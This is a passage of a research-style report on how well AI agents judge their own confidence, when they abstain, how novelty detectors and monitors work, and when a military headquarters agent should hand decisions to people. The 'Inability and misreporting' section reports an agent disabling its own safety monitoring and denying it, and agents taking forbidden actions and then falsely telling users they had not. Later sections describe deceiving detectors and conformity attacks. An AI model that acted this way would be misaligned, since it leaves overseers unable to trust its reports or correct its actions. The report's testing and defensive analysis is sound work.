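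Instead of asking the system how confident it is, testers can look at token probabilities, which show how likely a language model was to choose each word or part of a word it wrote. But these reflect uncertainty about wording as well as facts. A model may split its probability between "four trucks" and "a convoy of four" when it has the count right, and give "five trucks" a high probability when it has misread the film. Users of closed models often can't get these probabilities.

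A third method is to run the agent several times and count how often the answers match. Disagreement is a useful warning, but repeated runs often make the same mistake, and then their wrong answers match. Eight runs also take eight times as much computation, and the answers can't be compared until the runs finish. An agent that has already sent a real drone somewhere can't try again from the same starting point.

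*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on web-research and expert exam questions, using five open-weight models up to Kimi K2.6. Asking the model to state its confidence at the final step worked best overall, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Perplexity, a common token-probability measure, was close to chance for Kimi K2.6, at 0.53 to 0.58. Agreement among eight runs worked fairly well but mostly trailed stated confidence, except on the exam questions.

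A second model can also check the first one's work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), the same underlying model wrote software fixes and reviewed them once they were finished. For one fix that failed, the reviewer saw a small, plausible change and gave it an 85 per cent chance of being correct. A reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still drop the new data, and gave it 25 per cent. Looking for bugs lowered the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5, but more than doubled the cost of a review, to $0.52.

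For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the bug-hunter lowered its estimates about equally for good and bad fixes, so it got no better at telling them apart. Using models from different companies may not help much either. When Kaddour and colleagues asked three models beforehand whether a task would succeed, the models gave the same verdict on 87 per cent of tasks. Only 13 per cent of those shared verdicts were right, so a commander who was reassured by the agreement would usually have been misled.

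The remaining method is to train a predictor on past successes and failures. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at each step its chance of completing the task. The tasks took place in three simulated environments, including a household and a web shop. On recorded runs, training raised its AUROC from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85.

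Some of that gain may reflect how long an attempt has run rather than foresight, because failing attempts tend to take more steps. A formula using only the step number and output length matched or beat the trained model in two of the three environments. After removing this effect, Hathidara still found some real signal, at 0.63 to 0.81. In live runs, the trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it would probably fail, but had more difficulty telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. This would help a staff decide which tasks to give the agent, but would be less useful for catching a mistake partway through a task.

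Training also made token probabilities unreliable as a warning signal. Before training, they predicted success better than the model's stated confidence did. After training, the model gave high probability to nearly every token it wrote, and in two environments the probabilities were highest on the steps that failed. A test office that relies on token probabilities would have to check after every update that they still predict success.

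### Recalibration, and why it stops working

If an agent's stated confidence is 90 per cent but it is right 60 per cent of the time, testers can correct the figure. They collect cases with known outcomes, fit a curve that maps stated confidence to the actual success rate, and check the curve on held-out cases. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, while temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a constant so that its probabilities become less extreme.

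Rescaling a model's confidence scores can greatly improve their calibration. Kaddour and colleagues found that Platt scaling reduced the ECE of GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary reviews from 0.42 to 0.01. But this rescaling keeps the cases in the same order, so the AUROC stayed at 0.58. The reviewer's recalibrated scores match its success rate on average, but they are still nearly useless for choosing which fixes to check.

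The correction also depends on how hard the cases are. For example, an agent might mark its fusion decisions "high" or "low" confidence, and give a high mark to 90 per cent of its right decisions and 30 per cent of its wrong ones. In an exercise where 80 of 100 decisions are right, 78 get a high mark and 72 of those are right, so testers label "high" as 92 per cent likely to be right. Then the enemy starts using decoys, and only half the decisions are right. If the agent still marks the same shares of right and wrong decisions high, 60 of 100 decisions get a high mark and 45 of those are right, which is 75 per cent rather than the 92 per cent on the label.

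*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) cites research on methods for correcting this kind of shift, but they require an estimate of how the mix of cases has changed, which a headquarters under attack may not have. The example also probably understates the problem, because good decoys would make the agent's wrong answers look more confident too. Recalibration doesn't solve the separate problem of detecting such unfamiliar conditions.

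### Predicting success before, during and after a task

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, though most did better than chance at telling which tasks they could do. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except in Anthropic's Claude family.

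In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine contracts, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure, with half of the tasks within the model's ability. Declining a contract is much like handing back a decision. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its losses to accept about half the contracts, the right number, and its profits rose. But its AUROC didn't improve, so it had mainly become more cautious. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made roughly no profit.

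The models chose sensibly given their estimates, which were too high. This is moderately good news for handback, because it suggests that an agent with better estimates would make better decisions about when to stop.

Barkan and colleagues tested whether agents get better at judging their chance of success as they work through a task, which should give them more evidence. They asked ten models for a new estimate after every tool call on 499 software repairs. Only four, including GPT-5.1 without extended reasoning, were significantly better at telling success from failure at the end than after the first step. The Claude Sonnet models, up to Sonnet 4.5, became more overconfident as they worked.

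Kaddour and colleagues used 100 harder repairs and newer models. They asked for estimates before the work, at three points during it, and after it:

| Model | Actual success | Average prediction afterwards | AUROC before | AUROC halfway | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

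All three models were slightly better at telling success from failure before seeing any work than after reviewing the finished fix. With only 100 tasks, the differences could be luck (Claude's 0.64 has a confidence interval from 0.49 to 0.78), but a plausible explanation is that tidy work reassures the model reviewing it. On one task, the model first gave a 45 per cent chance of success because an exact setting would be hard to find without a reference. After seeing tidy code, it raised its estimate to 82 per cent, but the code failed. A well-written course of action could reassure a reviewer in the same way.

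Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence fell during the work in 97 per cent of Claude's runs, and by about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. A rule that handed back a task whenever confidence fell would have interrupted almost every run. Barkan and colleagues found the reverse for Claude, but with different models and tasks. They also asked the agent doing the work, whereas Kaddour and colleagues showed the partial work to a separate copy of the model. An agent may judge its own unfinished work less harshly than an outside reader does.

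The web-research experiment gives the most encouraging result, but only for confidence measured at the end of the task. Halfway through, no signal had an average AUROC above 0.60, and none reached 0.70 even when the task was 90 per cent complete. Li, Yu and colleagues attribute this to path switching. In 87 per cent of runs on one set of questions, the agent changed its line of search at least once, so its early confidence was about an approach it later abandoned. They recommend waiting for the final confidence figure and restarting if it is low.

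That advice suits an agent that only reads web pages. A planning agent can also wait if the deadline leaves time for a person to take over. But an agent that reassigns units as it goes may do damage before it has a useful confidence figure.

Final confidence was probably much more informative for web research than for software because the research agents could better check their answers. An agent that finds a person matching every clue in the question has good evidence that it is right, whereas the programming agents never saw the tests used to judge their work. Fusion sometimes offers similar confirmation, for example when a second drone films the same four trucks, but an agent can rarely confirm that a course of action is right before someone carries it out.

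### Declining to answer or act

Some questions have no right answer for the agent to find, because a fact is missing or the question rests on a false premise. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that a model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones but barely separated wrong answers from unanswerable questions. An agent asked which of two convoys is hostile therefore needs some way to recognise that perhaps neither is, because staff can't infer that from a low confidence score.

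*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, many of them unanswerable. Larger models were little better at declining to answer, and training for step-by-step reasoning made models 24 per cent worse at it on average.

Newer models vary widely in how often they decline to answer. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions on Arctic research, each with an option to abstain. They then replaced the right answer with a wrong one and asked again. Before the change, GPT-5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2 per cent of questions, Claude Fable 5.1 on 36 per cent and GPT-6 Astra on 63 per cent. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and by 11 for Astra.

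A model that doesn't know the answer has good reason to abstain whether or not the right answer is among the options, so the small rise doesn't necessarily mean the models are insensitive to its removal. The published figures imply that when the right answer was available, Astra was right on about 92 per cent of the questions it chose to answer, compared with about 58 per cent for Sol, which answered nearly everything. Astra seems to have chosen questions it could answer, but when the right answer was removed, it still picked a wrong one on 26 per cent of questions. AI models wrote and checked the questions without expert review, so some of the supposedly wrong options may be defensible.

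Factual recall shows a similar contrast. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one. The rate was 92 per cent for Sol and 51 per cent for Astra. On a revised set of questions, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first overall, with 79 per cent of answers right. Its net score of 67 implies that about 12 per cent were wrong, so when it lacked the right answer, it gave a wrong one more often than not. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, at about 4 per cent, but a tiny model called LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8 per cent, so a low rate is no evidence that a model knows much.

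For a headquarters, tests of agents that act are more relevant. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair the agent should go ahead, and in the other a single change means it should stop or ask. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Of the 17 models tested, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5 per cent, with Claude Opus 4.7 almost level.

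Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, with an average score of 28 per cent and a best of 40 per cent. In one example, a file's own data gave its version as 2024 while the official register listed 2025, and the agent should have stopped to query the mismatch. A similar problem arises in fusion when two sources disagree about one convoy. Models were also no more likely to refuse tasks that would change something than tasks that only asked for a report.

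An agent can also ask for the missing fact and carry on. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or muddled three to five pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks, and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated human questions. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 91 per cent of the time with full information and 39 per cent when it had to ask. GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 86 to 17 per cent.

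The scoring is strict, because a model that misses one gap out of five fails the whole task. But Opus found only 61 per cent of the gaps and GPT-5.4 found 23 per cent, so strict scoring isn't the main reason for the fall. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask better questions, and the improvement carried over from one kind of task to the other.

### Why training encourages guessing

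*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess because training and tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) shows the effect of such rewards on a small model, Qwen3-8B. Training it with rewards for right answers made it more accurate at mathematics but raised its calibration error from 0.312 to 0.362.

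Developers can change the reward. If an agent's true chance of being right is p and it states c, its expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

which is lowest when c equals p. An agent penalised by this score does best by giving its honest estimate. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), adding such a term to the usual reward kept accuracy about the same and improved calibration, including on subjects outside the training material.

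Another option is to reward stopping directly. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1 point for success, 0 for an error, and an amount in between for a safe fallback such as admitting ignorance. If the fallback is worth 0.8, the agent should attempt a task only when its chance of success is above 80 per cent. Standard training methods often worked badly with this reward, and some models learned to fall back every time. With a modified method, a small model's error rate on competition mathematics fell from 79.1 to 8.9 per cent, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The model could solve at most about a fifth of the problems anyway, so most of the answers it gave up would have been wrong.

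These training experiments used small models and competition problems, which have one right answer to reward. Still, they suggest that overconfidence results partly from how developers train agents, so a military buyer could reasonably ask a supplier what reward its agent received during training for stopping.

### Inability and misreporting

An agent that reports high confidence in a bad plan may be unable to detect that the plan is bad, or it may have the information and fail to report it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found internal signs that reasoning models detect when a problem is unsolvable, although their answers don't report this. In AgentAbstain, when the reason to stop appeared only during the work, 74 per cent of failures came after a tool had already given the agent that information.

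Training can teach an agent to stay silent about trouble even if it has nothing like an intention to deceive. If an agent earns its reward by finishing tasks, and reporting trouble means a person takes the task away, training will favour versions of the agent that report less trouble. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring and then denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

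Liu, Zhang and colleagues found a milder version in about one in ten of GPT-5.1's runs on tasks where it should have changed nothing. The agent took the forbidden action and then told the user it hadn't. In some of these runs the agent may have noticed the problem too late, but the user still gets the same false assurance. Testers therefore have to compare what an agent reports with the log of what it did.

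There is also evidence against widespread misreporting of confidence. Barkan and colleagues found that models' stated confidence strongly predicted which contracts they accepted, which would be surprising if the figures didn't reflect the models' actual estimates. But their models had no incentive to appear confident. A military tester could add one by running the same cases twice, telling the agent in one set of runs that low confidence will end its task and in the other that it will have no consequences. If the agent reports higher confidence in the first set, it is misreporting to keep its task.

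The two faults need different remedies. Recalibration or a better predictor may help an agent that can't judge its own work. An agent that slants its reports could learn to get around recalibration, so either the developer has to change what training rewards, or the headquarters has to get its warnings from a checker that isn't rewarded for finishing the task.

### How far this carries to command and control

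Almost all these experiments had an answer key or a set of software tests, so researchers could score every confidence figure soon after the agent gave it. In command and control, outcomes often come late or never. A commander who picks one of three courses of action never learns how the other two would have gone. If the agent's confidence influences the choice, commanders will also carry out few low-confidence plans, and nobody can check whether the agent was right to doubt the rest.

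The outcome of an operation may not show whether the agent was right. A sound plan may fail because the enemy got lucky, and a strike on the wrong vehicles may leave no identifiable wreckage. Without reliable outcomes, testers can't recalibrate an agent in service or use its record to train a predictor of its errors. They can do both in exercises, where they know where every vehicle was, but the corrections may not hold in real operations.

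Open-ended research is a somewhat closer comparison because results arrive hours after the agent has committed to a course of action. In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent running machine-learning experiments declared its work "in strong state" when its score was about 17, against 3,395 for the method it was trying to beat. It made such statements after changing code or starting a job, before checking any results. A planning agent could similarly claim that its plan is going well after issuing tasks to units that have yet to report.

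The poor results probably carry over to command and control better than the good ones. Software repair has clean data and no enemy trying to fool the agent, so a model that can't spot its own bad code is unlikely to do much better with jammed sensors and decoys. The AUROC of 0.85 for finished web research is harder to rely on because it came from questions with definite answers that the agent could often confirm. None of these experiments measured how well staff officers judge their own work on the same tasks, and officers may not be good at it either. Barkan and colleagues cite a study in which language models were about as good as people, or better, at judging their own answers to trivia questions.

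An agent's stated confidence is more useful to testers when it concerns a claim that somebody can check. In an exercise, testers can check whether two tracks are one convoy, or whether the aircraft in a plan have enough fuel. A 70 per cent confidence that a plan will succeed is almost impossible to score. For the quality of a whole plan, the best available measure may be whether qualified planners would accept it. Planners often disagree, so even an agent with excellent judgement would look mediocre against one planner's verdicts, and testers would need several planners to grade each plan.

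## Detecting situations outside the tested conditions

An agent can remain highly confident when it meets something entirely new. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for a very common type of neural network. These networks divide the space of possible inputs into regions and score every label with a linear formula within each region. Beyond a certain distance from the training data, moving further in the same direction never leaves the region. The scores keep growing at different rates, so the gap between the top score and the rest widens without limit and the stated confidence approaches 100 per cent. Temperature scaling, which recalibrates confidence by dividing the scores by a fixed number, doesn't help because the gap still grows without limit. The proof doesn't strictly apply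 to images, because pixels have a maximum brightness, but the problem occurs there too.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give a more intuitive reason in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A classifier estimates which of its known labels fits best, not whether any of them fits. A network trained only on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane a dog. In tests of 14 image models, the usual confidence measures missed over 60 per cent of unfamiliar images on average, with a threshold that falsely flagged 5 per cent of familiar ones.

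Language models are trained on far broader data, but their confidence also becomes less informative on unfamiliar material. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) tested models that label names in text. One model's confidence separated right from wrong labels with an AUROC of 0.92 on familiar text, but about 0.62 on news and tweets. The AUROC for a small generative model fell less, from 0.80 to about 0.70, but that model could still give the same wrong answer repeatedly. Testers therefore need a check that doesn't depend on the agent's own confidence.

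### Envelope rules and plan checks

The simplest check is a list of rules taken from the operating envelope. Software outside the agent compares current sensor types, weather, unit types and the age of each report with the tested limits, and raises an alarm if any falls outside them. This needs no training, and an officer can read the reason for the alarm ("radar data 40 minutes old, limit 15"). The rules miss conditions that nobody listed and conditions that no instrument measures, such as local fog when the only weather station is at an airfield 50 kilometres away.

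A situation can also satisfy every rule and still be unfamiliar to the model. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a car that reads European traffic signs. A rare European sign is within the car's declared conditions, unlike a Chinese sign, but the training images may include too few examples for the model to learn it.

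A rule about the age of data can fail when an agent keeps information from earlier watches. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that maintains a picture across several watches and passes on its own inferences mixed with the original observations, without labeling either. If it enters yesterday's inference with today's time, the inference will pass the rule as fresh. To prevent this, the software has to record the source and time of each observation when it arrives and keep that record attached to anything the agent infers from it.

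Rules can check the agent's output as well. A physics check catches a plan that sends an aircraft beyond its range. It can also catch errors in the fused picture. If a truck appears to cover 30 kilometres in five minutes, the picture has probably merged two trucks into one. But a physically possible plan can still target a convoy that doesn't exist. Checks against doctrine catch departures from normal practice, including good ones, so their alarms are better used to prompt a review than to block the plan.

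### Novelty detectors and disagreement

A statistical novelty detector can catch unusual inputs that nobody thought to list. It turns each input into a set of numbers called features, records where familiar inputs cluster, and measures how far a new input is from the nearest cluster. It misses differences that the features don't capture. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A distance-based detector distinguished the dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.54, because the network's training had not required it to learn features that separate cats from dogs. Detection improved slowly with model size, and the features that worked best for one kind of novelty worked worse for others.

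For an agent built on a language model, testers also have to decide what counts as familiar, since almost any military report resembles something in the model's training data. They could define it by the inputs from their own trials, so that an alarm means the input is unlike anything they tested. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) takes a similar approach with models that check other models for unsafe behaviour, and treats anything that differs from the checker's own training set as new. A small checker combined with a novelty detector did better than a checker 20 times larger used alone.

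Another check compares different models or sources. An inflatable tank may look right on film but wrong on a thermal camera, and the mismatch is a warning even if neither sensor's operator has seen a decoy before. This check misses errors that the models or sources share. Models often make the same mistakes, as in the software repairs where three models usually agreed and were usually wrong. Sources can also share an origin, so three reports that trace back to one patrol provide no more independent confirmation than one.

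### Monitoring assumptions

Every plan depends on predictions, such as when a convoy will reach a bridge, so a monitor can check whether events match them. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) tested this with a small ground robot. Before setting off, the robot simulates its journey ten times, which gives a range of expected positions for each second. On the way, the monitor calculates a surprise index, the total probability of all positions less likely than the one it observes. If the robot should be 10 metres along its path, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, the index is 0.32 at 11 metres, 0.05 at 12 and 0.003 at 13.

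In simulation the index averaged 0.88 when the robot had an accurate map, 0.16 when it crossed an unmapped area that slowed it down, and 0.08 when an unmapped wall blocked its path. Each check of the index took 0.003 seconds, while simulating the rest of the journey to re-estimate the chance of success took 46 seconds. The system therefore checks the index constantly and runs the simulation only after a surprise.

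The same team had already found that such reassessment helps in simulated deliveries. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023), obstacles moved partway through each task without the robot's knowledge. Over 100 attempts, a robot that reassessed its destination after a surprise completed significantly more deliveries than one that assessed it only at the start. When the obstacles stayed still, the two robots did equally well.

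This kind of monitor covers only the variables its designers chose. If its predictions are very vague, hardly anything will count as a surprise. An enemy who behaves as expected until the ambush also won't trigger it.

Monitors can also follow a language-model agent's steps. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) trained monitors only on healthy runs, which avoids collecting examples of every failure. The system restarted each flagged run from its last fact-gathering step. This recovered 45 per cent of failures, against 16 per cent for simple resampling, and raised overall success from 52 to 73 per cent. A staff could do the same with a draft plan, but not with an order that units have begun to carry out.

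### Machines that model their own competence

Some researchers have tried to give machines a general model of their own abilities. DARPA (2019) launched its Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme (CAML) because autonomous systems couldn't report when weather or lighting had changed how well they could perform. One contractor, BAE Systems, built software whose first release could detect an environment the system had not trained for, according to Shephard Media's *DARPA machine-learning programme includes audit software*.

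*Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) reports BAE's results from a simulated self-driving car. The researchers used 80,000 images in conditions such as rain, snow, dusk and night, and trained a network on half of them to judge the distance to obstacles. A second model learned which conditions affected the network's performance, and identified them correctly more than 95 per cent of the time. Its estimates of the network's performance had a fidelity of 80 per cent when it used a coarse summary of the conditions, and 99 per cent when it used the full detail.

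These are good results for conditions the developers had put into the simulator. Planer and Sierchio don't report a test with a kind of weather left out of training, which is what unfamiliar situations call for. The programme, DARPA's *CAML*, is now complete. Its approach seems most useful for finding weak spots within the tested conditions, so that a commander knows, for instance, that the agent judges distances poorly after dark.

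*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) divides a related idea, "machine self-confidence", into five factors: whether the machine has understood the user's intent, how well its model of the world matches reality, how good its planning method is, how likely the plan is to achieve an acceptable outcome, and how well the machine has done on similar tasks. The paper gives detailed methods for assessing planning quality and expected outcome, and Conlon and colleagues' surprise index is a method for assessing the world model.

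The factors depend on each other. In the robot experiment, the estimated chance of success started high, dropped when the robot reached the unmapped slow area, and fell almost to zero at the wall. The estimate was far too high until the robot sensed the obstacles and added them to its simulation. An expected-outcome score is therefore unsafe without some check on the model behind it. The method also needs a model that can simulate the task. An agent that plans in prose doesn't automatically have one, but a headquarters could connect the agent to a wargame simulator.

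Later work trains language models to judge their own ability directly. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning gave the best balance between learning this skill and keeping the ability to solve problems, and that the skill carried over to some unfamiliar tasks. But if such a model misunderstands the situation, the error could affect both its plan and its self-assessment.

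### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers and guarantees how often the set will include the right one. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes it as needing no assumptions about the model and few about the data.

Suppose testers want the set to include a vehicle's true type at least 90 per cent of the time. They show the model 99 vehicles of known type and record the probability it gives to each vehicle's true type. They take the tenth lowest of these probabilities, say 0.15. For each new vehicle, the set contains every type to which the model gives at least 0.15. If the model gives 0.70 to truck, 0.20 to troop carrier and 0.10 to bus, the set is truck or troop carrier. A poor model can meet the 90 per cent target too, but its sets will be larger and less useful.

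The guarantee holds on average over all cases. If nine in ten vehicles are trucks, the sets could include the true type for 95 per cent of trucks but only 45 per cent of other vehicles and still reach 90 per cent overall. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that no method can give the same guarantee for every case without further assumptions.

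The guarantee also requires the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that the cases were equally likely to arrive in any order. An enemy who changes tactics breaks this condition. In a civilian example, Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, calibrated models for eight supply-chain tasks on data from February to July 2020 and tested them on data from later in the pandemic. The share of prediction sets containing the right answer fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and 77 on another. Standard detectors flagged a change in the data for all eight tasks, but the size of the change was almost no help in predicting which models would fail. An alarm may therefore be right that a situation is new even when the agent could have handled it.

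Sometimes the failure is easy to spot. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) moved models from one network-traffic dataset to another. Two of them still chose the right label 77 to 78 per cent of the time, but their label sets never included it, because no label reached the old threshold and nearly every set was empty. A run of empty sets is a clear warning that people can notice without knowing the right answers.

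A failure can also go undetected. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated prediction sets for language models answering multiple-choice questions alone, then showed the models a fabricated conversation in which other agents all gave the same wrong answer. The share of sets that included the right answer fell from 90 to 74 per cent. The questions hadn't changed, so a detector monitoring only the questions would have found nothing unusual. When the conversation changed the largest tested model's answer from right to wrong, 71 per cent of the sets contained only the wrong answer. A planning agent that reads its subagents' reports could be misled in the same way.

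Recalibrating on recent cases can restore the guarantee, but only if somebody knows the right answers for them.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms if unfamiliar situations are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 situations lie outside the tested conditions, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them while falsely flagging 5 per cent of the other 990. It gives 9 true alarms and about 50 false ones, so only about 15 per cent of its alarms are true.

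| Detector | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, falsely flags 5% | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| Catches 100%, falsely flags 5% | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| Catches 90%, falsely flags 1% | 9 | 10 | 48% |
| Alarm if either of two 90%/5% detectors fires | 9.9 | 97 | 9% |
| Alarm only if both fire | 8.1 | 2.5 | 77% |

Catching every unfamiliar situation hardly changes the share of alarms that are real, while cutting false flags to 1 per cent more than triples it. Requiring two detectors to agree raises the share further, but misses about two of the ten unfamiliar situations instead of one. The last two rows assume that the detectors make independent errors, which is optimistic if both use the same camera. At the same 5 per cent rate of false flags, the confidence measures that Li, Lu and colleagues tested would catch fewer than four of the ten, so at most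 about 7 per cent of alarms would be real, a much lower share than in any row of the table.

These shares matter because officers who find that six in seven alarms are false may stop checking them. The shares also depend on how often situations fall outside the envelope. If an enemy offensive puts 200 of 1,000 situations outside it, the first detector gives 180 true alarms and 40 false ones, so 82 per cent are real. Testers should therefore report how often a detector catches unfamiliar situations and how often it flags ordinary ones, so that commanders can work out the share of real alarms for the conditions they expect.

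### Deception and the agent's choice of sources

An opponent who knows about the detector can try to make a strange situation look ordinary, for instance by disguising missile launchers as supply trucks. Developers can train a network to give low confidence on strange inputs, but an attacker can search for inputs the training missed. Hein and colleagues found that networks trained this way on random noise images were still highly confident on slightly altered versions of those images. Training on the worst alterations the researchers could find worked better. But Li, Lu and colleagues found that training on strange examples cut one network's accuracy on altered but recognisable images by more than 10 per cent.

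Keeping the detector secret offers limited protection. Hu and Su tested an attacker who had no access to the target system and used a different model to guess which questions it would find hard. Attacking only the tenth judged hardest reduced the share of answer sets that contained the right answer by 36 percentage points on those questions. In a similar attack guided by the target's own confidence, the overall share fell by only 4 points, so someone monitoring the average could easily have missed the attack.

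An enemy may find it easier to make ordinary situations look strange, for example by putting odd panels on supply trucks or repeatedly jamming a radar for short periods. If this made 200 of the 990 ordinary situations trigger the first detector in the table, true alarms would fall to about 4 per cent of all alarms. The staff might then raise the threshold or switch the detector off, and the enemy could launch the real attack. Red teams should try both kinds of deception. Testers should also include checks that use different physical evidence, because faking camera images, radar returns and fuel records together takes more work than faking one of them.

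All these checks are also weaker when the agent chooses its own sources. If an agent maintaining a picture of the sea around some warships never queries the sonar that would contradict the radar, the checks will detect no disagreement, and a novelty detector that receives only the agent's inputs will register nothing unusual. The way the agent chooses sources can also change as its memory grows, so that its inputs no longer resemble the calibration cases even if the enemy has done nothing new.

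The independent check therefore needs its own access to sources. It could query a few random sources that the agent didn't choose and compare the results with the agent's picture. An envelope rule could also require the agent to consult a minimum set of sources before it declares an area clear. Both measures use sensor time that others may want, and random queries can still miss a small gap. Testers can measure how well the check works by planting a contradiction in a source the agent tends to ignore and recording how long the check takes to find it.

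## Setting the rule for handing a decision to a person

A low confidence figure or a novelty alarm suggests that the agent may be wrong, but not that a person would do better. People make mistakes too, and passing them a decision takes time. A handback rule has to compare the likely harm from letting the agent decide with the likely harm from handing the decision to a person.

### The cost rule

Chow worked out the basic rule for pattern-recognition machines in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). If declining to answer carries a fixed penalty, the machine should decline whenever its expected loss from answering exceeds that penalty. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule formally for a penalty that can vary from case to case. In a headquarters, a person decides when the machine declines, so the penalty includes that person's mistakes as well as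 the delay.

Let p be the agent's chance of being right and q the person's, L the loss from a wrong decision, and H the cost of the handover. Keeping the decision has an expected loss of (1 − p)L, and handing it back has an expected loss of (1 − q)L + H. The agent should therefore hand back when

p < q − H/L

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives the same threshold for a junior AI agent that can pass its work to a senior one.

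Suppose that a wrong decision causes a loss of 100, the person errs 10 per cent of the time, and the delay from handing back adds a loss of 5. Handing back then has an expected loss of 10 + 5 = 15, so the agent should hand back any decision on which its confidence is below 85 per cent. If overload raises the person's error rate to 25 per cent, the expected loss from handing back rises to 25 + 5 = 30 and the threshold falls to 70 per cent. An agent that is 80 per cent confident should therefore hand the decision back unless the person is overloaded.

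The threshold also depends on the stakes. If the loss from a wrong decision is only 20, perhaps because a misdirected drone can soon turn round, the threshold falls to 65 per cent. If the loss is 1,000, the threshold rises to 89.5 per cent. It never exceeds the person's reliability of 90 per cent, however high the stakes. Above that level, the person is more likely than the agent to be wrong, so handing over the decision would make a disaster more likely.

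Staffs will find it hard to put numbers on these losses. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which deals with content moderation, calculates the cost of a review from the reviewers' time and hourly pay, but in a headquarters the main loss from delay is missed opportunities. The rule needs only the ratio H/L, though, which officers can estimate by saying how many needless interruptions they would accept to prevent one wrong decision. If they would accept 20, the ratio is 5 per cent, as in the example.

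For a long task, *Knowing When to Ask for Help* adds the cost of the agent's remaining work when setting the threshold. If finishing would take ten more steps that cost 0.5 each, the threshold rises from 85 to 90 per cent. This favours handing back before the agent has spent much effort. But an agent's early confidence is often a poor guide to whether it will succeed, so the earliest handbacks would rest on the least reliable confidence estimates.

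### Errors in the confidence figure

If the agent reports 90 per cent confidence on decisions that it gets right only 70 per cent of the time, it will keep them under a threshold of 85 per cent. The expected loss is then 30 per decision, compared with 15 for handing it back. An underconfident agent wastes people's time. If it reports 80 per cent confidence on decisions that it gets right 95 per cent of the time, it hands them back at a loss of 15 each, when the expected loss from keeping them is only 5.

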